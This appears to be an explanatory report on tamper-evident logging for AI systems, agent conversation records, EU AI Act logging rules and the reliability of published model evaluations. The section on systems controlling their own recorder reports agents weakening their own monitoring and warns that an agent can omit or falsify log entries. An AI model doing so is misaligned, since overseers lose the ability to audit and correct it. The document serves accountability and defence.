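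*Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) described the logs as untrusted and relied on readers comparing roots to catch split views, in which an operator shows different versions of a log to different readers. But the 2021 revision says that an operator can use split views to get around the checks, so readers have to treat each log as a trusted third party. The mathematics hadn't changed, but browsers still had no standard way to exchange what they had seen. Privacy is one obstacle, because a browser that queries a log about a certificate reveals which site its user is visiting.

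### Witnesses

A log can have independent organisations, called witnesses, countersign each root, so that it doesn't rely on readers to compare roots. A witness remembers the last root it signed and asks for a consistency proof before it signs the next one, so an honest witness never signs both sides of a split view. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a system for sealing records of what AI agents do. It credits Syta and colleagues with the witness method and adopts it to fill the gap that Certificate Transparency left.

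How much protection witnesses give depends on how many signatures readers require. Suppose there are five witnesses and readers accept a root only if four have signed it. Two conflicting roots would need eight signatures, so at least three witnesses must have signed both. If readers require three signatures, one dishonest witness is enough. If they require only two, the operator could show one version to two honest witnesses and the other version to two more, without any witness signing both. In general, with n witnesses and t required signatures, a split view needs at least 2t − n dishonest or hacked witnesses.

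The calculation assumes that the witnesses are independent. Five witnesses that all run on the provider's own cloud account give little more protection than one.

Haber and Stornetta had a similar idea in 1991. In their second scheme, the hash of a document determines a random set of other customers, each of whom signs the hash and the date. A forger would have to keep altering the document until its hash gave a set made up only of accomplices. If a tenth of customers were willing to lie and the set had ten members, that would take about 10 billion attempts on average. A modern computer can make that many, but a set of 20 would raise the number to 10²⁰.

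New log designs are starting to include witnesses. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, has "cosigners" that sign views of a certificate log to assert that the log is operating correctly.

### Registering claims with SCITT

The same kind of log can hold signed claims about AI models. In 2026 the IETF published a general design for such logs, called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust), as RFC 9943. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, describes its parts.

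| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Whoever signs the claim | A firm that tests models |
| Signed statement | The claim and its signature | "The model with this hash scored 96% on claim summaries" |
| Registration policy | The operator's rules for accepting statements | Only approved testing firms may register |
| Receipt | The operator's signed proof that the log contains the statement | An inclusion proof |

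The testing firm signs its statement and sends it to the log's operator. The operator checks the signature, applies the registration policy, adds the statement to the log and returns a receipt. The firm can attach the receipt to the statement and give both to the insurer, which can check them without contacting the operator. In the standard's example, the receipt for the last entry in a log of eight contains three hashes.

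The operator must also register its policy and its list of accepted signing authorities in the log. An auditor can then repeat any decision to accept a statement, using the rules that applied at the time. Otherwise an operator could relax its rules for a favoured firm and later claim they had always been that loose.

SCITT is stricter than Certificate Transparency because its operator must add a statement to the log before releasing the receipt. A certificate log first returns a signed promise to add the certificate within a fixed period, and a bad certificate can be in use for up to twice that period before auditors can see it.

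If a statement is too large or confidential to send, the issuer can register only its hash. This works well for a long test report, but anyone could discover something like a claim's severity rating by hashing the four possible ratings and seeing which one matched. Adding a long random number before hashing prevents this.

The standard calls the log's history irrevocable, but it lets an operator whose receipt-signing key has been stolen roll the log back to a point before the theft and continue with a new key. To an insurer that holds a root from after that point, the rollback looks the same as tampering, and the insurer would have to decide whether to believe the operator's explanation.

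### Does transparency stop false claims?

Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their design: "Transparency does not prevent dishonest or compromised Issuers, but it holds them accountable." If an approved testing firm invented the 96%, the operator would still register the claim and issue a receipt.

The firm can no longer deny making the claim or quietly reword it. If another tester later measures 80%, the firm can register a correction, but the original figure stays in the log with the firm's signature on it. A firm that cares about its reputation therefore has a reason to check its results before signing.

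Still, "holds them accountable" seems slightly too strong. The log preserves evidence, but someone else has to find the false claim and act on it. The standard does not cover liability or damage to reputation. Some claims are also much easier to check than others. Anyone with a model's files can check a claim about their hash, but perhaps nobody outside the firm can check a score from a private test.

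Issuers can also choose what to register. The standard advises relying parties to reject statements that lack a receipt from a log they trust, which makes it harder to persuade anyone with an unregistered claim. But if the firm tests a model, gets a bad result and never writes a statement about it, the log won't show that the test took place.

### The exact guarantee

Once an operator has given an outsider a root that covers a set of entries, anyone who holds that root can check the log against it to detect whether those entries were later changed, removed or reordered. This assumes that nobody has broken the hash function. To detect a split view, someone must also compare roots or rely on witnesses.

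The guarantee starts only when the operator hands over the root. If the provider does this every midnight, it can rewrite the day's summaries undetected until then. Giving the insurer a receipt with each summary removes most of that opportunity.

A failed proof shows the insurer that the log no longer matches the saved root, but it doesn't restore the old entry. Crosby and Wallach consider it impractical to stop a dishonest operator from destroying records it holds, so the insurer needs its own copy of each letter and summary. With that copy, an old inclusion proof and a root signed by the provider, the insurer could show a court what the log used to contain even if the provider had deleted everything.

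Finally, a log reveals tampering only if someone checks it. If the operator knows that nobody will ever check a particular root, it can tamper with the entries under that root without being caught. Crosby and Wallach suggest that auditors could check a random sample of roots, which works well against an operator that cheats often. Suppose auditors check 1% of the roots that customers receive. An operator that gives a customer a root and then drops the entry from everyone else's version has a 99% chance of going undetected if it does this once, but less than a 1% chance if it does it 500 times. The lawsuit over the burst pipe depends on a single summary, so the insurer should check that entry itself rather than rely on random audits.

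## What do logs of AI interactions show, and what do they miss?

In the lawsuit over the burst pipe, the insurer might blame the provider, claiming that its summary left out the page-three statement about mould and a child with asthma. The provider might respond that the summary included the statement. A tamper-evident log can show that nobody has changed an entry since a certain date, but that only helps if the entry recorded the right information accurately in the first place.

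### What an entry needs to contain

In the draft *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026) propose a common format for recording what AI agents do. Agents are models that act through software tools, for instance by searching files or sending email. The table lists eight things an investigator would want to know about the insurer's exchange and shows how the draft treats each.

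| Information | What it would help settle | In the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Whether all four pages arrived | Optional |
| Output | What the summary said | Optional |
| Model identifier | Which model the provider says it used | Required |
| System prompt | Whether hidden instructions caused the omission | No dedicated field |
| Sampling settings | How much chance was involved | No dedicated field |
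| Tool calls and results | What else the model looked up or did | Required in each tool entry |
| Time | When the exchange took place | Optional |
| Signer | Who vouches for the record | Optional |

If the system prompt, which holds the service's hidden instructions, included one to leave out medical details, that would explain why the summary doesn't mention asthma. Sampling settings control how randomly the software picks each word. Lowering one of them, temperature, increases the odds of a likely word over an unlikely one. If "kitchen" has a probability of 0.6 and "ceiling" 0.3 at a temperature of 1, the odds are 2 to 1, and they rise to 4 to 1 at 0.5. If the log doesn't record these settings, an investigator can still read what the model wrote, but will find it harder to tell whether it left out the asthma by chance.

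The format lets providers add their own fields, so they could record both. But each provider might name and define those fields differently, which a common format should prevent.

More surprisingly, the text of the messages is optional. A file that names a session, a model and a provider would conform to the draft even without a letter, a summary or any times. A signed record must include a start time, but in a header that the signature doesn't cover. An insurer that wants records in this format should therefore specify in its contract which fields the provider must fill in.

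The draft is still an individual proposal that the IETF doesn't appear to have adopted. Minutes from the IETF (2026) show that on July 22 a working group discussed carrying these records inside vCon, a format for storing conversations such as phone calls. One participant asked whether the records should include system prompts, but the draft's second version, dated August 31, still has no field for them. The group also heard a proposal that might suit the insurer better, because it records how a model produced a summary or transcript, including the prompts and temperature.

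### Proving what the summary said

Suppose first that only the provider keeps a log, and it produces an entry in which the summary mentions the asthma. The provider could have rewritten that entry and every hash after it, but an insurer that never saved a root can't show this. The insurer has its own copy of the summary, but the provider can reply that the insurer edited it, so the court would have to decide whom to believe. Many companies are probably in this position now. Seyedkazemi Ardebili read the documentation of eleven tools for tracing AI agents in June 2026 and found none that made stored records tamper-evident.

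The insurer is much better off if the provider signs each response. The insurer can then show the court the summary with a valid signature that it couldn't have forged. The provider has to accept the summary as its own or claim that someone stole its key.

The signature should cover both the summary and a hash of the letter as the provider received it. The insurer can then hash its own four pages and show that the two hashes match. Otherwise, the provider can say that page three never arrived, or that the summary belongs to a different letter.

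The insurer could still mislead the court by requesting five summaries and presenting only the worst. The provider would need its own log to reveal the other four.

A signed receipt can also help if the provider loses or hides its log entry. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a system that checks each AI request against a fixed policy and returns a signed receipt for the decision. A customer who keeps the receipt can ask the provider for the matching record. If the provider can't produce it, the customer still has evidence that the record once existed.

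In the third arrangement, an independent party holds commitments, which are hashes that tie the provider to particular contents without revealing them. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) calls this party an evidence custodian. The provider signs a record containing hashes of the input and output and sends it to the custodian, which checks that the record continues the existing chain and returns a receipt. The provider can't replace or backdate the record without the custodian's help, and the custodian's copy survives even if the provider goes out of business.

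A dishonest provider could deliver one summary to the insurer and send the custodian the hash of a more favorable one. Two years later, the custodian's record would support the provider. The insurer therefore needs to compare the receipt with the summary as soon as both arrive, or also insist on a signed response.

Emirdag states that the proposal's guarantees do not hold if the provider is also the custodian, and that a separate provider and custodian could collude to fabricate records. The proposal is an individual draft that was due to expire on October 15, 2026 unless Emirdag renewed it.

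### How the Agent Flight Recorder works

Two companies in a dispute may never have agreed on who should keep the logs. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) addresses this by publishing commitments on a public blockchain, a shared database that many independent computers maintain.

For each action, their software records eight kinds of information:

- the action the model proposed
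- the safety rules that checked it
- any human approval
- the command that ran
- its effects
- the documents and other context the agent used
- the versions of the code involved
- any agent that delegated the task

The recorder links these events in a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree for every 100 of them. It combines each tree's root with the previous published value and puts the resulting 32-byte hash on the blockchain. At one event per second, someone who takes over the machine could rewrite at most about the last 100 seconds of events undetected.

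The median time to record an event was 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for a plain log, and each event took up 512 bytes instead of 272. Publishing the hashes for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself, at the assumed prices. These figures come mostly from synthetic workloads, but replaying 38 events from real coding agents produced a similar pattern.

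In tests on a log of 10,000 events, the hash chain alone missed edits to the last event, because no later hash depended on it. Adding the Merkle trees fixed that. Only the published hashes revealed a second, internally consistent version of the log.

Separate fields also made the log easier to search. When the team searched the text of the plain log for a particular safety check, they got 79 events, of which one was relevant. A search of the recorder's fields returned only the relevant event.

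### Events that never reach the log

Bindschaedler and colleagues state that they do not aim for a complete log. Their software protects the events it records, but an action that bypasses it leaves no entry. For instance, a provider's engineer might rerun a failed batch of letters on a test server that has no recorder and send the summaries to the insurer by hand.

Numbering log entries can expose some missing records, but not all. Emirdag's design numbers records in sequence and treats a gap as evidence that someone suppressed a record, even if an attacker controls the software that captures events. That seems too strong, because if the software drops an event before numbering it, the next event gets the number and there is no gap. The insurer would do better to keep its own count of the letters it sends. If it sent 1,000 letters and the log shows 999, the log is missing a record.

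Seyedkazemi Ardebili measured how complete NovaFabric's records were across ten test scenarios. NovaFabric recorded every expected model call and every expected tool call made through MCP, a common protocol for connecting models to tools. But it captured only about 65% of the types of evidence the scenarios called for, because it doesn't yet record some categories of event. A log of every model call can therefore lack evidence that an investigator needs.

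### Records lost in a crash

An honest provider can also lose entries. When software writes to a file, the operating system often keeps the data in memory before saving it to disk. If the provider returns the summary and the machine loses power before the entry is saved, the insurer has a summary that the provider has no record of.

Beshane measured how much the system slows down when it avoids this by waiting for records to be saved to disk. With four parallel workers, the median time per request rose from 0.14 milliseconds without waiting to 16 milliseconds with waiting, and throughput fell from about 27,000 requests a second to about 242. The customer's receipt includes a signed statement of whether the system had finished saving the record.

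A language model usually takes seconds to write a summary, so an extra 16 milliseconds hardly matters. The limit on throughput could matter more, because the system saves records one at a time to keep them in order, and adding workers only makes each of them wait longer. At 242 requests a second, it can handle about 21 million a day, probably more than any insurer needs, but a large provider would have to run many logs in parallel. Beshane tested the system on a single Apple computer, and other disks could be much faster or slower.

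### False entries in an intact log

Suppose the provider's software sends the letter to a cheaper model because the expensive one is busy. The logging software copies the model's name from the insurer's contract, so it records the expensive model. The entry is false, even though nobody lied and every hash and signature is valid.

Beshane acknowledges that the system commits to whatever model names, user names and times other software supplies, without verifying them. Seyedkazemi Ardebili warns that whoever holds NovaFabric's signing key can deliberately sign a false record, and that no later check will detect it.

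Supporters of the conversation-record format have been inconsistent about what a signature proves. In their slides for one IETF meeting, they promised "Cryptographic proof that recorded = actual behavior". In their slides for the next meeting, *Verifiable Agent Conversations*, they wrote "A signature proves the signer — not the truth of the contents", which is more accurate.

The draft recommends getting timestamps from an independent service or a transparency log, because a signer can otherwise backdate a record. An outside timestamp shows that the record existed by a certain time. This would stop the provider from writing an entry during the lawsuit and passing it off as two years old, but it wouldn't reveal an entry that was false when it was first written.

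### When a system controls its own recorder

An agent that can run commands on its own machine may be able to turn off logging or edit the logs. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring.

The draft by Birkholz and colleagues warns that an agent that controls its own recording can omit or falsify entries. It includes a separate field for the recording software, so readers can tell the recorder from the agent. But the field contains only a name and an optional version number, and anyone can fill it in, so it doesn't show that the agent had no control over the recorder.

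A better safeguard is to have several parties keep records. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that the user's software, the agent and any outside service each record what is visible to them, using a shared identifier to link the records. In its example, a user asks for a cheap flight and ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket after the request passes through the user's own agent, a booking agency's agent and an airline's agent. With a record from each, an auditor could find out where the request for a cheap fare was lost.

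The service's log is especially useful because it records the request that arrived, regardless of what the agent says it sent. An agent that falsified its own log would also have to alter the service's log to make the two match. The same approach would work for the burst-pipe letter if the insurer recorded what it sent and the provider recorded what it received.

Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that the proposal can't help if a service refuses to record what happened, or if all the parties collude.

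### Written reasoning

Many models write out some reasoning before they answer, and a log can include it. For the burst-pipe letter, the reasoning might read, "Page three repeats the damage description, so the summary can skip it." An investigator might take this as the reason for the omission.

A model's written reasoning may not give the real cause of an omission from a summary, because that reasoning is model output like any other. For instance, the omitted text might have had less influence on the summary because it was in the middle of a long document. The conversation-record draft lists this kind of mismatch between stated and actual causes among the problems it is meant to expose. A log can expose a mismatch when the reasoning conflicts with a recorded action, as when a model writes that it will only read a file and then deletes it. If the reasoning and the action agree, the log still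 doesn't show that the reasoning produced the action.

Bindschaedler and colleagues leave reasoning out of their recorder. They argue that its form varies between providers and model versions, that it raises concerns about privacy and intellectual property, and that a provider's contract may forbid logging it. Some providers also encrypt it, so the insurer couldn't read it even if it were logged.

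Recording the reasoning still seems worthwhile where the contract allows it, because it can suggest what to investigate. For example, the insurer could remove the supposedly repeated damage description from page three and see whether the model still leaves out the asthma.

### Keeping the letters private

The policyholder's letter contains a child's health information, so the insurer can't put it in a public log. The usual solution is to encrypt the letter and summary, store them elsewhere and put only their hashes in the log. Kühlewind and Birkholz recommend allowing this for any conversation that a company registers publicly.

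A court may need to see one letter without seeing thousands of others. The Agent Flight Recorder makes this possible with three levels of keys. A master secret generates a key for each batch of events, and the batch key generates a separate key for each event. Someone with an event key can't use it to compute the batch key. The provider can therefore give the court the key for one letter, and the court can decrypt that letter and check it against the published hash. But if the court orders the provider to hand over the batch key, the court can read the whole batch.

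Disclosing only part of a session is harder when one signature covers all of it, because removing a single entry invalidates the signature. The slides on the conversation-record format suggest a separate record for each tool call when a company expects to disclose or redact only part of a session.

Hashes can also reveal guessable values, as with the claim severity ratings. Emirdag's format keeps the SHA-256 hash of each sensitive value it removes, without adding a random number, so a redacted date of birth would be easy to recover. Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that an entry in a public log reveals when an exchange took place, even if the hash reveals nothing about the contents.

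Deletion is harder, because a tamper-evident log exists to prevent entries from disappearing. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, companies may not keep personal data longer than they need it, and people can ask them to erase it. The law makes exceptions, including for data needed for legal claims, so the insurer could probably keep the letter while the lawsuit continues. Afterwards it would need a way to delete the letter without breaking the log.

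One method is to destroy the encryption key and leave the hash in place. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that deleting an event key isn't enough in their system, because anyone with the batch key can regenerate it. They propose destroying or replacing the batch key. But anyone with the master secret can regenerate the batch key, so the provider seems to need to destroy that secret too. Using an independent random key for each letter would avoid the problem, though the provider would have to store many more keys. It is unsettled whether destroying keys counts as erasure under the GDPR. Bindschaedler and colleagues say it depends on the jurisdiction, on how long the company keeps records, and on whether someone could link the remaining data to a person.

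### What EU law requires

The three articles of the EU AI Act that deal directly with logs apply only to "high-risk" systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance. A tool that summarises letters about burst pipes probably falls outside that list.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. The article specifies which fields to record only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include at least when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

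Article 19 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to keep these logs for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change these periods. Financial institutions must keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

Both duties apply only to logs under the organisation's control. An insurer that uses a hosted model might therefore comply while holding no log of what happened inside the provider's service. If it wants those records, it has to negotiate for them.

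None of the three articles requires tamper evidence. An ordinary database that an administrator can edit could satisfy Article 12 if it records the right events. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that Article 12 doesn't prescribe cryptographic tamper evidence. This is closer to the text than Emirdag's description of the article as about "tamper-resistant logging", a phrase it doesn't contain.

The duties don't apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

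Technical standards may fill in some of the details before then. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging for AI systems, was still a draft when Birkholz and colleagues cited it in August 2026. A European standard covering logging, transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-1, also appears to be a draft, judging by the "pr" in its name. If the European Commission publishes a reference to the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it will be legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. A standard could require tamper evidence even though the Act doesn't, but companies could still show compliance in other ways.

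## What does a published evaluation establish?

The insurer also wants to know how well the model summarises claim letters in general. It can run its own tests, but developers and specialist firms usually test more widely, so it will rely partly on results that others publish. An evaluation record is a published account of what someone tested, how, and with what result. If the tester reported honestly, the record establishes that one version of a model got a certain score on certain questions under certain conditions. The insurer still has to judge whether its own letters and software are similar enough to those in the test for the score to apply.

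### What a reader needs to interpret a score

Suppose a testing firm reports that a model summarised 950 of 1,000 claim letters without a serious error, a score of 95%. The table lists what else the insurer would want to know.

| Information | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Snapshot (the exact version tested) | The provider may have pointed the same name at a newer version since |
| Test items | Letters about burst pipes may be easier than letters about subsidence |
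| Prompts | An instruction to mention vulnerable people could prevent the asthma omission |
| Tools | A model that can look up the policy may do better than one that can't |
| Number of attempts | The firm may have kept the best of several summaries |
| Grader | A doctor and a second language model may disagree about which errors are serious |
| Exclusions | Dropping failed runs raises the score |
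| Per-item results | The 50 failures may all involve the same kind of letter |

Some scoring choices can change a score greatly. If a model has a 60% chance of summarising a letter correctly, and the firm counts the letter as a success when any of five independent attempts is right, the expected score is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. Exclusions usually matter less. Suppose the model gets 950 letters right and 20 wrong, and crashes on the other 30. The score is 95% if the firm counts crashes as failures and about 98% if it leaves them out.

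A model's score also depends on the harness, the software that runs the test. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for the same model, LLaMA 65B, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects. The difference came from the harness.

For agents, the score also depends on the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and runs it step by step. On one agent test in the same collection, switching scaffolds substantially raised the accuracy of one version of Claude Opus and lowered that of another. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) describe two reports that used different scaffolds and gave the same model scores about ten points apart on a coding test. After an afternoon of reading, they still couldn't tell which score to cite.

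A test's answer format can hide a difference between models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's report on its o3 model. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% when they had to pick one correct answer. When the test's developer later required them to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

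### A bare score, a system card and a full record

If a sales page says only "95% on claim summaries", the insurer can't even work out the margin of error, because it doesn't know how many letters the firm used in the test.

A developer publishes a system card with a new model to describe the model's tests and their results. The card usually names the tests and explains some of their conditions, so a reader can spot some problems, such as an easy answer format. But the reader has to trust the developer about what happened on each question.

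A full record adds transcripts containing every prompt, the model's complete answer and the grade. With these, the insurer could regrade the summaries by its own standards, or check how the model did on letters that mention a child's health.

Batzner and colleagues show that per-item results can reveal problems that an average score hides. They reran three models on fourteen tests from HELM, a public collection of evaluations, and compared each result with the official one. On one reasoning test, the official answers from Pythia, an open research model, were empty and had scored zero, while the reruns produced real answers with low scores. Someone who saw only the official average would probably have blamed the model. On another test, the official run and the rerun had used different questions, even though both followed the same recipe.

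A tester could still invent the transcripts. If the model is downloadable, anyone can rerun a sample of them, although some answers will differ by chance. With a hosted model, the insurer also has to establish that the provider is serving the model the firm tested.

### How much a score varies by chance

A different set of 1,000 letters would probably have given a slightly different score. If the letters are a random sample, the typical size of this variation, called the standard error, is

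√(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0069,

where p is the score and n is the number of letters. That is about 0.7 percentage points. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 times as large, or about 1.4 points, so the model's true success rate is plausibly anywhere from 93.6% to 96.4%.

If a rival model scored 96% on a separate sample of 1,000 letters, the insurer couldn't conclude that the rival was better, because the margin of error on the difference between the two scores is about 1.8 points. Testing both models on the same letters and comparing their results letter by letter would usually give a clearer answer, which is another reason to publish per-item results.

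Short tests are much less precise. Reed and colleagues describe a private 33-question test of bioweapons knowledge in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4. If a model got half the questions right, its score would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points.

The formula accounts only for luck in the choice of questions, not for grading mistakes or the possibility that the insurer's customers write very different letters from the ones in the test.

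### Publishing the best of ten

Suppose the firm draws ten independent samples of 1,000 letters, tests the same model on each and publishes only the highest score. On average, the highest of ten such scores is about 1.54 standard errors above the true rate. For a model with a true success rate of 95%, that is about 1.1 percentage points, so the published score would average about 96.1% and understate the model's error rate by about a fifth.

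The insurer couldn't detect this from the published margin of error. A single sample has roughly a 2.5% chance of scoring above 96.4%, but the chance that at least one of ten samples does is about 22%.

Running the same 1,000 letters ten times and reporting the best score would inflate the score less, because the same letters would be hard in every run. The highest-scoring of ten versions of a model may be both better and luckier than the rest. Testing it again on new letters would show how much of its lead was luck.

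The firm would learn more by combining all ten samples. With 10,000 letters, the margin falls to about 0.4 points.

### Committing to a test plan

A transparency log can expose this kind of selection. Before testing, the firm writes a plan that specifies the snapshot, letters, prompts, number of runs, grader and exclusion rules, and it registers the plan's hash in the log. It then logs the start of every run before it knows the result, and logs the result afterwards. It publishes the plan with its score. If the firm reports only one of ten logged runs, the insurer can ask about the rest.

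The firm could still test the model on ten samples in private, find the luckiest one and then register a plan to use it. To prevent this, the plan could select the letters with a random number that nobody knows yet, such as the result of a future public lottery, so that the firm can't use private runs to pick a lucky sample. Alternatively, an independent organisation could choose the letters.

Neither defence stops a developer from training its model on similar letters or from choosing a kind of test that suits the model. A dishonest firm could also make up its results.

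Such commitments seem to be rare. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built a database of published results with a field for a link to a test plan registered in advance. The field was empty for all 635 benchmarks. This probably understates how often testers register plans, because the database draws mostly on leaderboards and other sources that wouldn't mention them.

### Llama 4 on LMArena

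In a well-known case of selective reporting, a company advertised a score from a different version of its model than the one it released. LMArena is a website that ranks models by having people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. On April 5, 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, and advertised an LMArena score of 1417, which ranked second. Meta noted in the announcement that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version". That version wrote longer and chattier answers, and people could not download it.

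LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. The site published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and updated its policies to emphasise fair and reproducible evaluation. It also added the version that Meta had released, which ranked around 32nd.

The votes were genuine, and the original ranking was right about the model people voted on. The ranking misled readers because they assumed it described the model they could download. A hash of the tested weights beside the score would have shown the mismatch.

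Singh and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta had also tested 27 private variants on LMArena before the release, though LMArena disputed parts of the study. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) cite this as an example of selective testing and warn that similar problems could arise with safety evaluations.

### What testers disclose in practice

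Moghadasi and Ghaderi checked how much twelve well-known benchmark papers disclosed about their own tests. Eight introduced tests for agents, and four introduced older tests in which a model answers questions or writes short programs. One auditor read each paper and its public code, and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of five fields: the benchmark's identity, the harness, the model's settings, the cost and a breakdown of failures. The harness field applied only to the agent papers.

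| Field | Agent papers | Older tests |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | 0.44 | not applicable |
| Model settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failure breakdown | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Mean score | 0.38 | 0.66 |

The harness field slightly raises the agent papers' average, which would fall to 0.36 without it. This follows from Moghadasi and Ghaderi's own figures, although they suggest that the field lowers the average. The gap comes from the other fields, especially cost and benchmark identity.

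This was a small pilot, and a second auditor might have scored several fields differently. It covered the papers that introduced the benchmarks, which are often years old, and not the reports companies now publish about their models. SWE-bench, a coding test, scored only 0.20, partly because its paper came out before most of the scaffolds people now use with it.

Every Eval Ever is a shared format and public database for evaluation results. By May 2026, it held results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, which had originally come in 31 formats. In 98% of entries, the service that ran the model was not listed or was marked as unknown.

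Reuel and colleagues combined that database with descriptions of the benchmarks and looked at about 102,000 results:

- 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting that someone would need to rerun the test.
- For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result.
- Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the team's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases.

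In 180 pairs where both the developer and an outsider had reported results, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them on average.

These figures probably make reporting look somewhat worse than it is. A developer might give a setting in its system card that a leaderboard leaves out, and the database might then copy the leaderboard. The 5% threshold also ignores sampling error, so chance may explain some of the disagreements. Reuel and colleagues took their results from Every Eval Ever, so the two projects aren't independent evidence.

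### Templates for better records

Several groups have proposed standard lists of what to disclose. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) reviewed 68 papers on evaluation reporting and sorted the problems into three groups: readers can't reproduce results, can't find or understand them, or can't hold anyone responsible for them. In response, they designed a short summary card and filled it in for several models using published information. The card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open-weight model, had no metric for six of its eleven capability tests and no safety results. Dhar and colleagues also want each card to link to a form for challenging its claims, with a named team that must respond.

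STREAM is a more detailed standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin and colleagues developed it with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. It has 28 criteria, some of which are alternatives. The criteria cover details such as the exact model version, the number of questions, the grading method, the margin of error and the performance of human experts.

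Reed and colleagues, two of whom also led the work on STREAM, applied the standard to the system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025, before the standard existed. Two analysts usually scored each test separately, and the companies could object before the team settled the scores. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were each met partly or fully by at least one card. No card met the other seven, which included giving a sample question and stating concretely what result would have disproved the card's conclusions.

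The companies could improve by copying one another. For the virology test, Google gave margins of error but no scores for human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave expert scores but no margins of error. Google's card showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than earlier Gemini models, but not how it compared with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores, the model scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and roughly the same on the rest, though the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test.

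A company could meet every STREAM criterion and still have run a bad test, because the standard covers only the reporting.

### Reasons to withhold

Full publication would let anyone check a result, but testers have some good reasons to hold material back.

Publishing a test set risks contaminating it. If a firm posts its 1,000 letters and model summaries online, developers may train future models on them, deliberately or not. A high score might then show only that a model had memorised the answers. The firm could instead publish a hash of the test set now and the letters when it retires the test. Readers could then confirm that the firm hadn't swapped the letters in the meantime. The firm could also publish half the letters and keep half private. If a later model did much better on the public half, that would suggest it had seen those letters before.

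Hazardous detail is a stronger reason to withhold material, because publishing it can't be undone. Test questions about making a pathogen more dangerous could help an attacker, and so could transcripts of a model's answers. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving such details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and printing its statement in the report. Readers then have to trust that body, but they no longer rely on the developer alone. Reed and colleagues add that readers could learn a lot about a private test from one sample question, redacted if necessary, which would give little of the test away.

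Developers may also want to protect trade secrets, such as a scaffold that took months to build. An independent body could inspect the scaffold and confirm that customers get the same one. Running the test in secure hardware might eventually reduce how much either side has to reveal.

None of these reasons explains most of the gaps in current records. Reuel and colleagues found that the settings missing most often were the maximum answer length, in 95.6% of cases, and the temperature, in 93.9%. Publishing these wouldn't contaminate a test or help anyone build a weapon, and they are rarely valuable secrets. Testers probably leave them out because nobody asks for them. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements in the twelve papers, and recommend that harnesses write the record automatically. Their example code adds about 30 lines to each of two existing agent programs.

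### What the law requires in late 2026

The EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep certain documentation and give it to authorities or to companies that build on the model. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. Providers must also publish a summary of the training data, but the Act imposes no general duty to publish test results.

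The EU's Code of Practice goes further, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that it is voluntary and that providers can show compliance in other ways. The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Under its Measure 10.2, companies that sign agree to publish summaries of their model reports, including risk assessment results, if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

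Regulators can ask for more than the public sees. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, including some about independent external evaluations.

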